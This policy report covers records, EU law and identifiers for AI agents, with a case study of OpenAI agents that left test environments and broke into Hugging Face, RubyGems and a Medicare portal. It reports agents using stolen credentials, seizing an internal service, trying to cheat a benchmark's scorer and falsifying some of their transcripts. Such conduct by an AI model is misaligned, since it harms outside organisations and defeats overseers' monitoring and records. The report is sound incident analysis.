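Chan and colleagues propose adjusting access in two ways. *Granularity* is the level of detail, which ranges from totals, to records without names, to records that identify people. *Quantity* is the number of records someone may see, which ranges from all of them to specified ones that the person must give a compelling reason to see. Each party should get the least access that serves its legitimate purpose. In the hiring case, a regulator could look for bias in group totals without reading anyone's application. In the email case, a customer needs identifiable information, but only about herself.

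An outside auditor can read the insurer's full log in confidence and publish a conclusion. This protects the other customers' privacy, and customers don't have to read code. But they must rely on the auditor, whom the insurer probably pays. O'Neill notes that the accounting profession discussed such conflicts of interest at length after the energy company Enron collapsed. A routine audit may also miss the one run that matters to a particular customer, or report an overall result that includes her case without mentioning it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a third-party adjudicator could approve access to identifiable records in an investigation. If a customer could take her complaint to such an adjudicator, the adjudicator could have someone check her case and report the result to her without opening the whole log.

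An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's organisation with continuing access, and so can examine a run before managers choose which extracts to show. This is especially useful when a developer uses its own agents internally. The Singapore Consensus notes that companies use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight, and calls for research on secure ways for authorities to monitor such use. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The benefit to the public depends on the evaluators' terms. If evaluators need the developer's permission to publish, they may improve its verification but leave affected people no better informed.

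Selective disclosure gives an outsider part of the evidence itself. The log that Bindschaedler and colleagues built allows this by encrypting each entry separately. But the published hash doesn't force the operator to supply any keys, and the designers describe the scheme as suitable for cooperative audits. An insurer could refuse to supply any keys, or could supply the key to the entry for the email and withhold the key to the entry for the blocked attempt.

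A single log entry is also too large a unit to disclose to one customer, because it holds forty people's data. When the email goes out, the insurer could build a Merkle tree from the forty records and log its root. To show a customer what the file revealed about her, the insurer would send her own record and at most six hashes, since six levels of hashing can cover 64 records. She, or someone helping her, could recompute the root and compare it with the log. Each record would need a secret random value added before hashing, because otherwise she could test guesses about other customers' data. The mail gateway, which sees the actual attachment, should compute the root so that she doesn't have to rely on the harness.

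Proving that her record was not in the file is harder. The insurer would have to sort the records by a code for each customer and have an auditor check the order. It could then show her two neighbouring codes, one before hers and one after, with no record between them.

Incident notices need less infrastructure, and their value depends on who receives them. A notice to the other firms that use the product lets them look for the same fault. The Singapore Consensus compares this to competing aircraft manufacturers sharing accident data. A notice to a regulator can reveal a pattern across companies. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator that receives complaints about an agent running financial scams. The regulator uses the identifier in the agent's transactions to find the agent's description, then asks the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. The customer also needs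 a notice to act on her own behalf.

### What EU law gives each side

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission published its interpretation of these duties in July in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

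According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, the guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* says the draft already applied this duty to third parties the agent encounters as well as the person who instructed it. The trade site emailexpert reports that the guidelines include the example of an agent emailing a person, where the email should carry an AI notice at the top. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

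The adjuster should therefore learn from the email itself that an AI agent acting for the insurer sent it. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists direct communication between system and person among the conditions for this duty. The duty does not extend to the forty customers, because the agent wrote about them but did not write to them.

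Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that an indirect causal link between the system and the harm is enough under the Commission's draft. For example, a provider would have to report a wrong medical analysis even if the harm came only after a doctor acted on it.

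Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office now exclusively supervises systems built by the same company as the model they use, and that it will receive serious-incident reports. Article 73 doesn't entitle the injured person to a copy of a report, whichever authority receives it.

Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them, since they can't request an explanation of something they don't know about. A rejected job applicant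 could use these rights, but the forty customers couldn't, because the agent made no decision about them. In practice, the rights depend on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027.

Data-protection law, which already applies, does more to protect the forty customers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer must report a breach of personal data to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the affected people without undue delay, in clear and plain language, if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at *high* risk. The insurer makes that assessment first, although the authority can order it to notify the customers. If the file held only claim numbers and the adjuster is bound to confidentiality, the insurer might reasonably decide that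 the risk isn't high. It could then lawfully complete its verification without telling the customers about the breach.

A customer can ask the insurer for her data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The insurer normally has a month to reply, and must tell her what data it holds about her and who has received it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to log data in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S. It ruled that a customer could learn when and why the bank's staff had consulted his data, but normally not their names, unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. The reason for withholding an AI agent's identity seems weaker, since an agent has no privacy to protect, but the case didn't concern agents.

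Article 15 also requires that the copy she receives not harm other people's rights, so the insurer can give her the part of the log that concerns her and remove the rest. In practice, the right of access helps her only if she suspects that something happened and the insurer kept a log.

Few individuals would sue over one disclosed record, but consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Such an organisation can hire someone to read technical evidence, which partly answers the objection that ordinary people can't, although the organisation still needs to find out that an incident occurred.

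### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois's audit law requires the developers it covers to undergo outside audits. An audit could reveal that a developer investigates incidents badly or keeps unreliable records, but customers would benefit directly only if someone also had to tell them about incidents that affected them.

President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies keep their word, the external auditor will examine controls that they might otherwise have judged themselves. None of the three measures would give the insurer's customers a notice, an explanation or access to evidence.

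## The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: who could establish what

Ten weeks before it signed the accord, OpenAI told the public that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, when they left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was the agents' developer, operator and principal, while Hugging Face was an affected party that had never agreed to deal with them. For a week after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not what it was, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

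### How the companies connected the events

The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity on its research network to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. | An alert from a security monitoring tool |
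| 5 July | OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. | Another alert and the service's settings |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off an intruder that had been active over the weekend. | Its own security monitoring |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in. It didn't know which model was behind it. | More than 17,000 recorded events |
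| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 19 July | OpenAI's staff noticed unexpected behaviour linked to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. | Another alert |
| 20 July | The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same agents. | Credentials, a hostname and an outside account that had turned up in both investigations |
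| 21 July | The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's. | OpenAI's statement |

In its announcement, Hugging Face considered two explanations for the model. Someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, or used an open model that had none. The company did not mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own unreleased model.

OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and made a routine request that Hugging Face replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered its role when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account. The companies identified the agents by matching these traces, without any signature or credential that named OpenAI's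 agents.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly one every 22 seconds. Most of the detail came from the agents' logs on an outside machine they had been using. Hugging Face retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own platform's logs.

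The agents controlled the outside machine, so they could have changed or deleted its logs. They had much less control over Hugging Face's platform logs, which could therefore serve as an independent record of the same actions, but only those that touched the platform. Any action elsewhere that left no entry in the recovered logs is missing from the 17,600, and Hugging Face claims to have covered only the actions it could recover.

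Most affected parties would not have had such a detailed record, because they can't normally retrieve logs from a machine that an intruder has been using. They might also have struggled to analyse it. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A small company with the same logs but no suitable hardware could have learned much less from them.

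Hugging Face used the records to work out which customers were affected. It found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, and had read some technical data about search queries. It could only infer that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions.

### What OpenAI added

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face had not identified them from its own records. OpenAI also said that, for the test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyberattack tasks. A week later, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

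The August report added that agents had run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and had downloaded four private code repositories.

The report also revealed what OpenAI knew before the attack. Besides the alerts in June and July, an internal team had noticed in May that agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face could not have discovered any of this from its own logs, however complete they were.

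Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for an internal service. OpenAI removed it from new runs on 5 and 6 July, after agents had misused it.

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Readers otherwise have to take most of the internal history on OpenAI's word.

### What METR and Redwood could establish with access

OpenAI also invited in researchers from METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI agents, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

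OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. From these, they established that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. About 95% of those agents ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR and Redwood also reached a different conclusion about the motive. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described agents looking for test solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could cheat it. The investigators could draw on the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have when it inferred a motive from the agents' actions. Such reasoning doesn't prove why an agent acted, but without it the investigators would have had little basis for choosing between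 the two explanations. A log in the Flight Recorder format would not have preserved this reasoning.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that these transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the comparison could not reveal an event missing from both.

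The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR reports that agents made small falsifications in about 7% of them and that most had minor gaps. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

OpenAI decided which period the investigators would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June to 13 July but adds that nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked, so they had no mandate to judge the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. They also could not collect their own data from OpenAI's systems, and they could not query the unreleased model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

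The investigators at first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a second, overlapping set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their report. If they had published after the first visit, their report would have been independent but based on a much narrower selection of evidence.

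Three people could not read millions of words in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that they had lied, although it noticed no specific case of lying.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But METR admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also appeared, criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation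 Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. METR's account supports part of this criticism. Its staff obtained a great deal of evidence, but OpenAI could have refused the additional transcripts, and readers can't inspect what OpenAI removed.

### The May activity at Hugging Face

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face two months before the break-in (published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, said in the article that agents took over two users' accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing parts of the network for a way in, but found no sign that they had succeeded.

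OpenAI's August report had mentioned one event on 13 May, when an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a biology file. The researchers told Reuters that the activity seemed to go further than the report described. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found, and was continuing its review. This reply doesn't refute the researchers, because OpenAI may well have disclosed the event without describing its full extent.

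Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the activity in May. That is possible, but OpenAI would also have had to act on it. Its staff investigated more serious activity on 27 June and let the test continue, then resumed testing two days after the alert on 5 July.

### RubyGems

RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby, knew in May that it was under attack. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) quotes a member of its security team announcing the attack on 12 May. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio*, the attackers uploaded more than 2,000 packages, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days. The people handling the attack assumed that humans were behind it. Uploads continued on a smaller scale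 until 18 June.

The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit group, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. This was weak evidence, like a name in a user-agent string. The group also found that the agents had accessed 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki, and used the same retrieval methods. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, and Willison considers the resemblance between the two cases the most convincing evidence.

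OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved. It described their work as "benign tasks" to retrieve public information and promised to keep investigating. That description fits the documents the agents collected, which were mostly public records from UK local governments, but it doesn't account for their attempt to steal RubyGems users' access keys. TecnoAndroid reports that Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs RubyGems, says the attempt failed, though Willison had considered the outcome unclear.

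The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them about its role in the attack. Willison thinks either OpenAI could not find the attack in its old logs, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff recognised the attack as their agents' work only after the Nightingale Collective found it. Both sources are unnamed, so their account is not conclusive. If they are right, OpenAI had not verified what its own agents did, so it could not have told RubyGems about it.

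### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's disclosure

In another case, OpenAI's agents gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

The first delay, from June until August, occurred because OpenAI had not yet established what its agents had done. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. It may have spent some of that time confirming the facts. Throughout this second delay, the government depended on OpenAI to pass on what it knew.

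Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026), so the public learned of the earliest test at least three months after it took place. In September, Anthropic revealed a fourth incident in which its agents had entered outside systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

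### What better evidence might have changed

Nobody has tested how these incidents would have gone with different records, so the following is inference from the known facts.

A public credential identifying OpenAI's agents would probably have made little difference at Hugging Face. The agents were using other people's credentials and had left the environment where OpenAI expected them to work, so their requests might well have carried no OpenAI signature. A separate internal credential for each test run would have been more useful, because OpenAI's staff could have used it to trace the misuse of the internal service to particular runs.

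OpenAI had transcripts of the attack and several alerts, but it did not promptly compare what the agents were doing with what the test allowed. If a recorder outside the agents' control had listed every outside connection, and a program had checked that list against the permitted connections, OpenAI might have noticed the attack while it was happening. The recorder would have had to cover the route the agents took.

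Published documentation might have shortened Hugging Face's search. If OpenAI had announced that it was running cyber tests with reduced safeguards and had given an address for urgent reports, Hugging Face would have had a reason to contact OpenAI before 20 July, although it might have had to ask several developers.

In May, the agents acted through real users' accounts, so an ordinary access log would have recorded the activity as theirs. Binding tokens to a key, as in DPoP, could have kept the agents from using the ones they found online. If the August incident report had listed every outside account the agents had used, Hugging Face could have checked its May records before an outsider did.

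RubyGems had the packages but no reliable evidence of who had made them. An OpenAI signature on the uploads would have identified the company in May, four months before the Nightingale Collective did. But an agent that opens its own account can upload packages without a signature. A log of the outside services OpenAI's agents contacted would have been a better safeguard, because staff could have searched it for RubyGems as soon as the attack became public. RubyGems could have learned whom to contact from published documentation, but not who had uploaded the packages.

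A similar log could have shortened the delay between June and August in the Medicare case. If the agent's requests had been signed, the portal's operators could have identified whose agent had visited. But once OpenAI knew about the access, better technical evidence could at most have helped it confirm the details. A published commitment to notify affected parties within a few days might have shortened the second delay, if OpenAI had kept to it.

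Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so precise documentation might have helped before the agents started. Anthropic could have written down the approved network settings, published or stored their hash, and compared it with a hash of each test's settings. This would have caught an accidental change. If the approved settings themselves contained the mistake, the hashes would have matched, and Anthropic would have needed a separate log of outgoing connections to discover that its agents were reaching real organisations. The three organisations could have learned whom to call from a credential on those connections.

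## Should agents be required to identify themselves?

For four months, RubyGems didn't know whose agents had attacked it. A law requiring every agent to carry an identifier might seem an obvious remedy. The argument for such a law has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents can harm people who never chose to deal with them.
2. Those people can obtain redress only if they can find a party responsible for the agent.
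3. A compulsory identifier would name that party.
4. Therefore, agents should have to carry an identifier.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a rule can help some people and still do more harm than good. The argument also needs the premise that the benefits of compulsory identifiers outweigh the harms. The main harms are a loss of privacy and the power the rule would give to whoever issues or checks the identifiers.

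### Three duties that share a name

A duty to identify an agent can mean disclosing that it is an AI, naming its operator or proving its user's authority. The adjuster in the email case would learn something different from each.

| Duty | What the adjuster would learn | What the adjuster still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose "I am an AI" | A program wrote the email | Whose program it was |
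| Name the operator | The insurer runs the program | Whether anyone at the insurer had permitted this email |
| Prove the user's authority | An employee had permitted the agent to write to this adjuster about this claim | Whether the attachment was the right one |

Existing rules and standards treat these duties separately. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns disclosing that a system is an AI. Web Bot Auth signatures name a company. The working group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes authenticating the person the agent works for.

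Identification helps people seek redress only if it names the agent's operator. A customer who knows only that "an AI" leaked her bank details has nobody to complain to. For a bank or an airline deciding whether to let an agent into someone's account, proof that the user authorized the agent matters more than the operator's name.

### What an identifier would contain

The most developed proposal is *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). It compares an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and lets people look up its maintenance and incident history. Each ID belongs to a single instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. The ID consists of a unique string and a set of attributes, which can include any information that might help someone dealing with that instance.

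Chan and colleagues suggest that the company running the system start by including three attributes in the system's ID: the system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that started it or that it started. The ID could also include the company's name, safety certificates or test results. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps let only government authorities see it.

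Several groups would have reason to ask an agent for an ID. Governments want to investigate fraud, and banks and telephone companies want to keep out agents that abuse their services. Individuals and businesses may want to know whether an agent is safe to deal with, and their software could check the ID.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts sub-agents with several AI providers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, whose provider can identify the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

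The case for IDs is stronger when an agent malfunctions and floods many discussion forums with spam. Each forum can only block the agent's account, and the agent can then move on to another forum. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, all the forums can report it to its provider. The provider can then shut the agent down, but only if it acts on the reports.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

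The cases at Hugging Face and RubyGems make the first premise hard to dispute. But the people it describes may never see the identifier. The insurer's agent would present its ID to the adjuster, not to the forty customers. Chan and colleagues distinguish parties that receive an ID while dealing with an agent from parties, such as auditors and regulators, that obtain it later from records. The ID would therefore help the customers only if the adjuster kept it and had to pass it on to them or to someone acting for them.

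The second premise is too strong, because compensation doesn't always require finding the culprit. Banks often refund victims of card fraud even when nobody finds the thief. In other cases, the victim already knows whom to approach. If an agent books a flight through a passenger's account, the airline has the passenger's name. An identifier is most useful when the agent is still active and no account or contract connects the victim to the operator, because it can help people find someone who can stop the agent.

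### Missing, false and useless identifiers

A criminal who runs an agent to commit fraud won't register it under his own name. The usual reply is that banks and telephone companies can refuse unidentified agents, so he would lose access to the services he needs. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connections, spread in a similar way. No central authority required it, but browsers began to warn people about sites without it, and it became the norm.

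This reply works only if the service can tell an unidentified agent from a person. A browser can always check whether a site has a certificate, but a site that receives an unsigned request can't be sure whether it came from a person or a program. The Web Bot Auth charter puts this problem out of scope. Suppose a site has a million visits a day, 1% of them from unidentified agents. If its software recognises 90% of those agents and misclassifies 1% of people as agents, it will turn away 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. The site could make all visitors prove they are human, but then the rule for agents would burden everyone else.

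Criminals can also borrow identifiers. Chan and colleagues expect some people to hesitate before lending an ID, since the borrower could ruin its reputation. They compare the remaining problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, where the seller checks a genuine ID but can't control what happens after the sale.

Even if an operator is willing to identify its agent, an agent that leaves its assigned task may use other people's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The operator could have a gateway add the identifier to everything that leaves its network, though an agent might still find a way around the gateway.

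A stolen identifier is worse than a missing one, because it points to an innocent party. Chan and colleagues warn that an accused user may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. They conclude that investigators should probably not rely on an ID alone or treat it as conclusive.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly released model without a provider that could issue an ID. The model's developer can't issue one either, since it doesn't know who has downloaded the weights. If services required IDs, these users would have to go through a commercial provider or do without the services. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated ID issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates. That would keep access open, but a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that the applicant controls a web address. An agent ID that was as easy to get might not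 name anyone whom someone harmed by the agent could sue.

Even an accurate name may be of little use if the operator is a shell company without assets or a foreign firm that ignores letters. An issuer could also require a deposit or liability insurance, but OpenAI could provide these more easily than a student running an agent at home. The third premise is therefore most reliable for established companies whose agents make ordinary mistakes, and least reliable for fraudsters and for agents that have escaped their operator's control.

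### One identifier, many websites

If a woman's agent presents the same identifier to a pharmacy, a recruitment site and a travel agency, the companies can compare their records and link her medicines, her job search and her holiday. If even one of them knows her name, all three can learn whose records these are. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way cookies track people across websites, and add that governments could force providers to reveal who uses a particular agent.

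The IDs would change with every new chat session, which limits this kind of tracking. A personal assistant that runs for months would keep its ID for much longer and so reveal more.

With selective disclosure, the pharmacy might learn that the agent's operator is a registered company without learning the user's name. But if the same unique string is visible on every visit, the companies can still link the visits. A site can also pass on any information it receives.

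*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to hide the string as well. An organisation called an anchor checks that an agent's operator meets its conditions, such as being a registered company, and issues a credential. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it holds a credential from this anchor, without revealing which credential. The website can limit how many requests each agent makes, but it can't use the credential to link an agent's visits or find out who runs the agent.

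This protects privacy but gives up the ability to trace an agent, which the argument for redress requires. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system doesn't support lists of banned agents or audits of a particular agent's behaviour. A site that was attacked could complain to the anchor, but the proof wouldn't show the anchor which of its customers was responsible. The design is an early draft without much security analysis. It is better suited to a site that wants to control its traffic volume than to a bank that may have to trace a payment.

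A compromise would be to give the agent a different identifier for each website and let its provider keep the list that connects them. The pharmacy and the travel agency could no longer match their records by identifier, but a court could order the provider to name the user behind an identifier. The woman would have to trust the provider to protect the list and resist improper requests for it. This seems the better arrangement where an agent can do serious harm, because anyone harmed could still seek redress without every site being able to track her.

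### Who decides which agents may enter

The IETF discussed the danger of gatekeeping before it began work on Web Bot Auth. In July 2025, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare gave a presentation, recorded in IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF* (2025), that listed avoiding choke points as an aim, for business decisions as well as for authorisation. The group's *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of automated visitors, but the charter that the IETF approved on 23 October 2025 asks the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The new wording seems narrower, because a system could have no technical bottleneck and still leave a few large companies to decide which agents most websites accept.

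The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, considers the whole approach dangerous. In a post republished as Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, it argues that signed identities would help websites block abusive bots, but also competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid. It warns that researchers, archivists and start-ups could lose access to public pages. EFF (2026) cites a precedent from before agents, in which Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who had used automated tools to study misinformation on its platform.

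Some Techdirt readers objected that AI companies' crawlers are overwhelming small websites, and that a site that closes because of the cost is no use to researchers either. Websites do need a way to limit this traffic, but for that they need to know how much each visitor is requesting, not who the visitor is. Anonymous credentials could be enough.

Online stores can require shopping agents to identify themselves and also refuse to deal with them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent in 2025, but accounts of the outcome differ. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that a court dismissed the case without barring Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that the ruling weakened Amazon's claim under federal anti-hacking law but left room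 for claims based on its terms of service.

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it less than two weeks later (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying text in their web requests, and Amazon complained that Muse did not. It also objected that an undisclosed third party could see customers' order histories. Meta had said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them, but this doesn't address the complaint about order histories.

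Amazon has a fair point about disclosure, and Digital Trends reports its claim that its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But identification alone wouldn't have got Meta's Muse onto Amazon's site. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes a statement in which Amazon wanted such applications to "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon, which develops agents of its own, admits no outside agents to its shop. An agent that identified itself would therefore be easier to block than one that imitated a person. A law that required identification but let platforms refuse every identified rival would penalise the agents that obeyed it.

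United Airlines went further on 11 November 2026 with new terms that prohibit AI agents from booking or changing tickets. An agent also needs written permission to use the airline's website or app, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. The ban covers agents that work under a traveller's supervision and bookings through travel agencies. United says it will cancel such bookings without notice. A traveller can't authorise an agent by sharing her password, so proof that she authorised it wouldn't be enough.

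United's main reasons are that agents with a customer's password might expose her data or spend her air miles by mistake, and that a passenger has to confirm personally at check-in that her bags contain no explosives. The check-in rule is a good reason to require a human at that step, but it doesn't explain a ban on agents booking flights. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, also gave a commercial reason: "I don't want to create another middleman."

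Delta Air Lines supports some dealings with AI assistants that properly authenticate themselves, and passengers remain responsible for what their assistants book, as news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung* reports. This policy gives an agent a reason to identify itself, and the airline knows whom to hold responsible if a booking goes wrong. It may be hard on a passenger whose assistant malfunctions, because she has to pay first and then seek compensation from the assistant's provider. United, by contrast, has not explained how it will recognise AI bookings made through other companies.

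These companies are mostly competing over future business. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* cites Uber's figures for the week of Halloween, when agents accounted for about 500 food orders and four rides out of 320 million trips and deliveries. Customers lose little today when a company blocks agents, but the rules companies set now could determine which agents can compete later.

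### China's codes and Estonia's change of plan

China has created identity codes for agents under a national standard that its market regulator released in June 2026. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that the standard consists of seven "guiding" rules on subjects including identity codes, identity management and the use of tools. At a conference in Beijing in July, agents in key industries received more than 2,000 unique, traceable codes.

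The rules are guidance, so the scheme does not yet impose a general duty to identify agents. Besides redress, the framework aims to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for further standards on agent identifiers. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan doesn't yet prescribe how an agent would prove its identity or its authority to act for a user. A traceable code will help someone harmed by an agent only if that person, or somebody acting for them, is allowed to trace it.

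In June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said the country would be the first to give AI agents official ID codes. The codes were meant to let people grant agents limited powers, such as viewing data but not making payments, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), so the plan concerned the user's authority more than the agent's identity.

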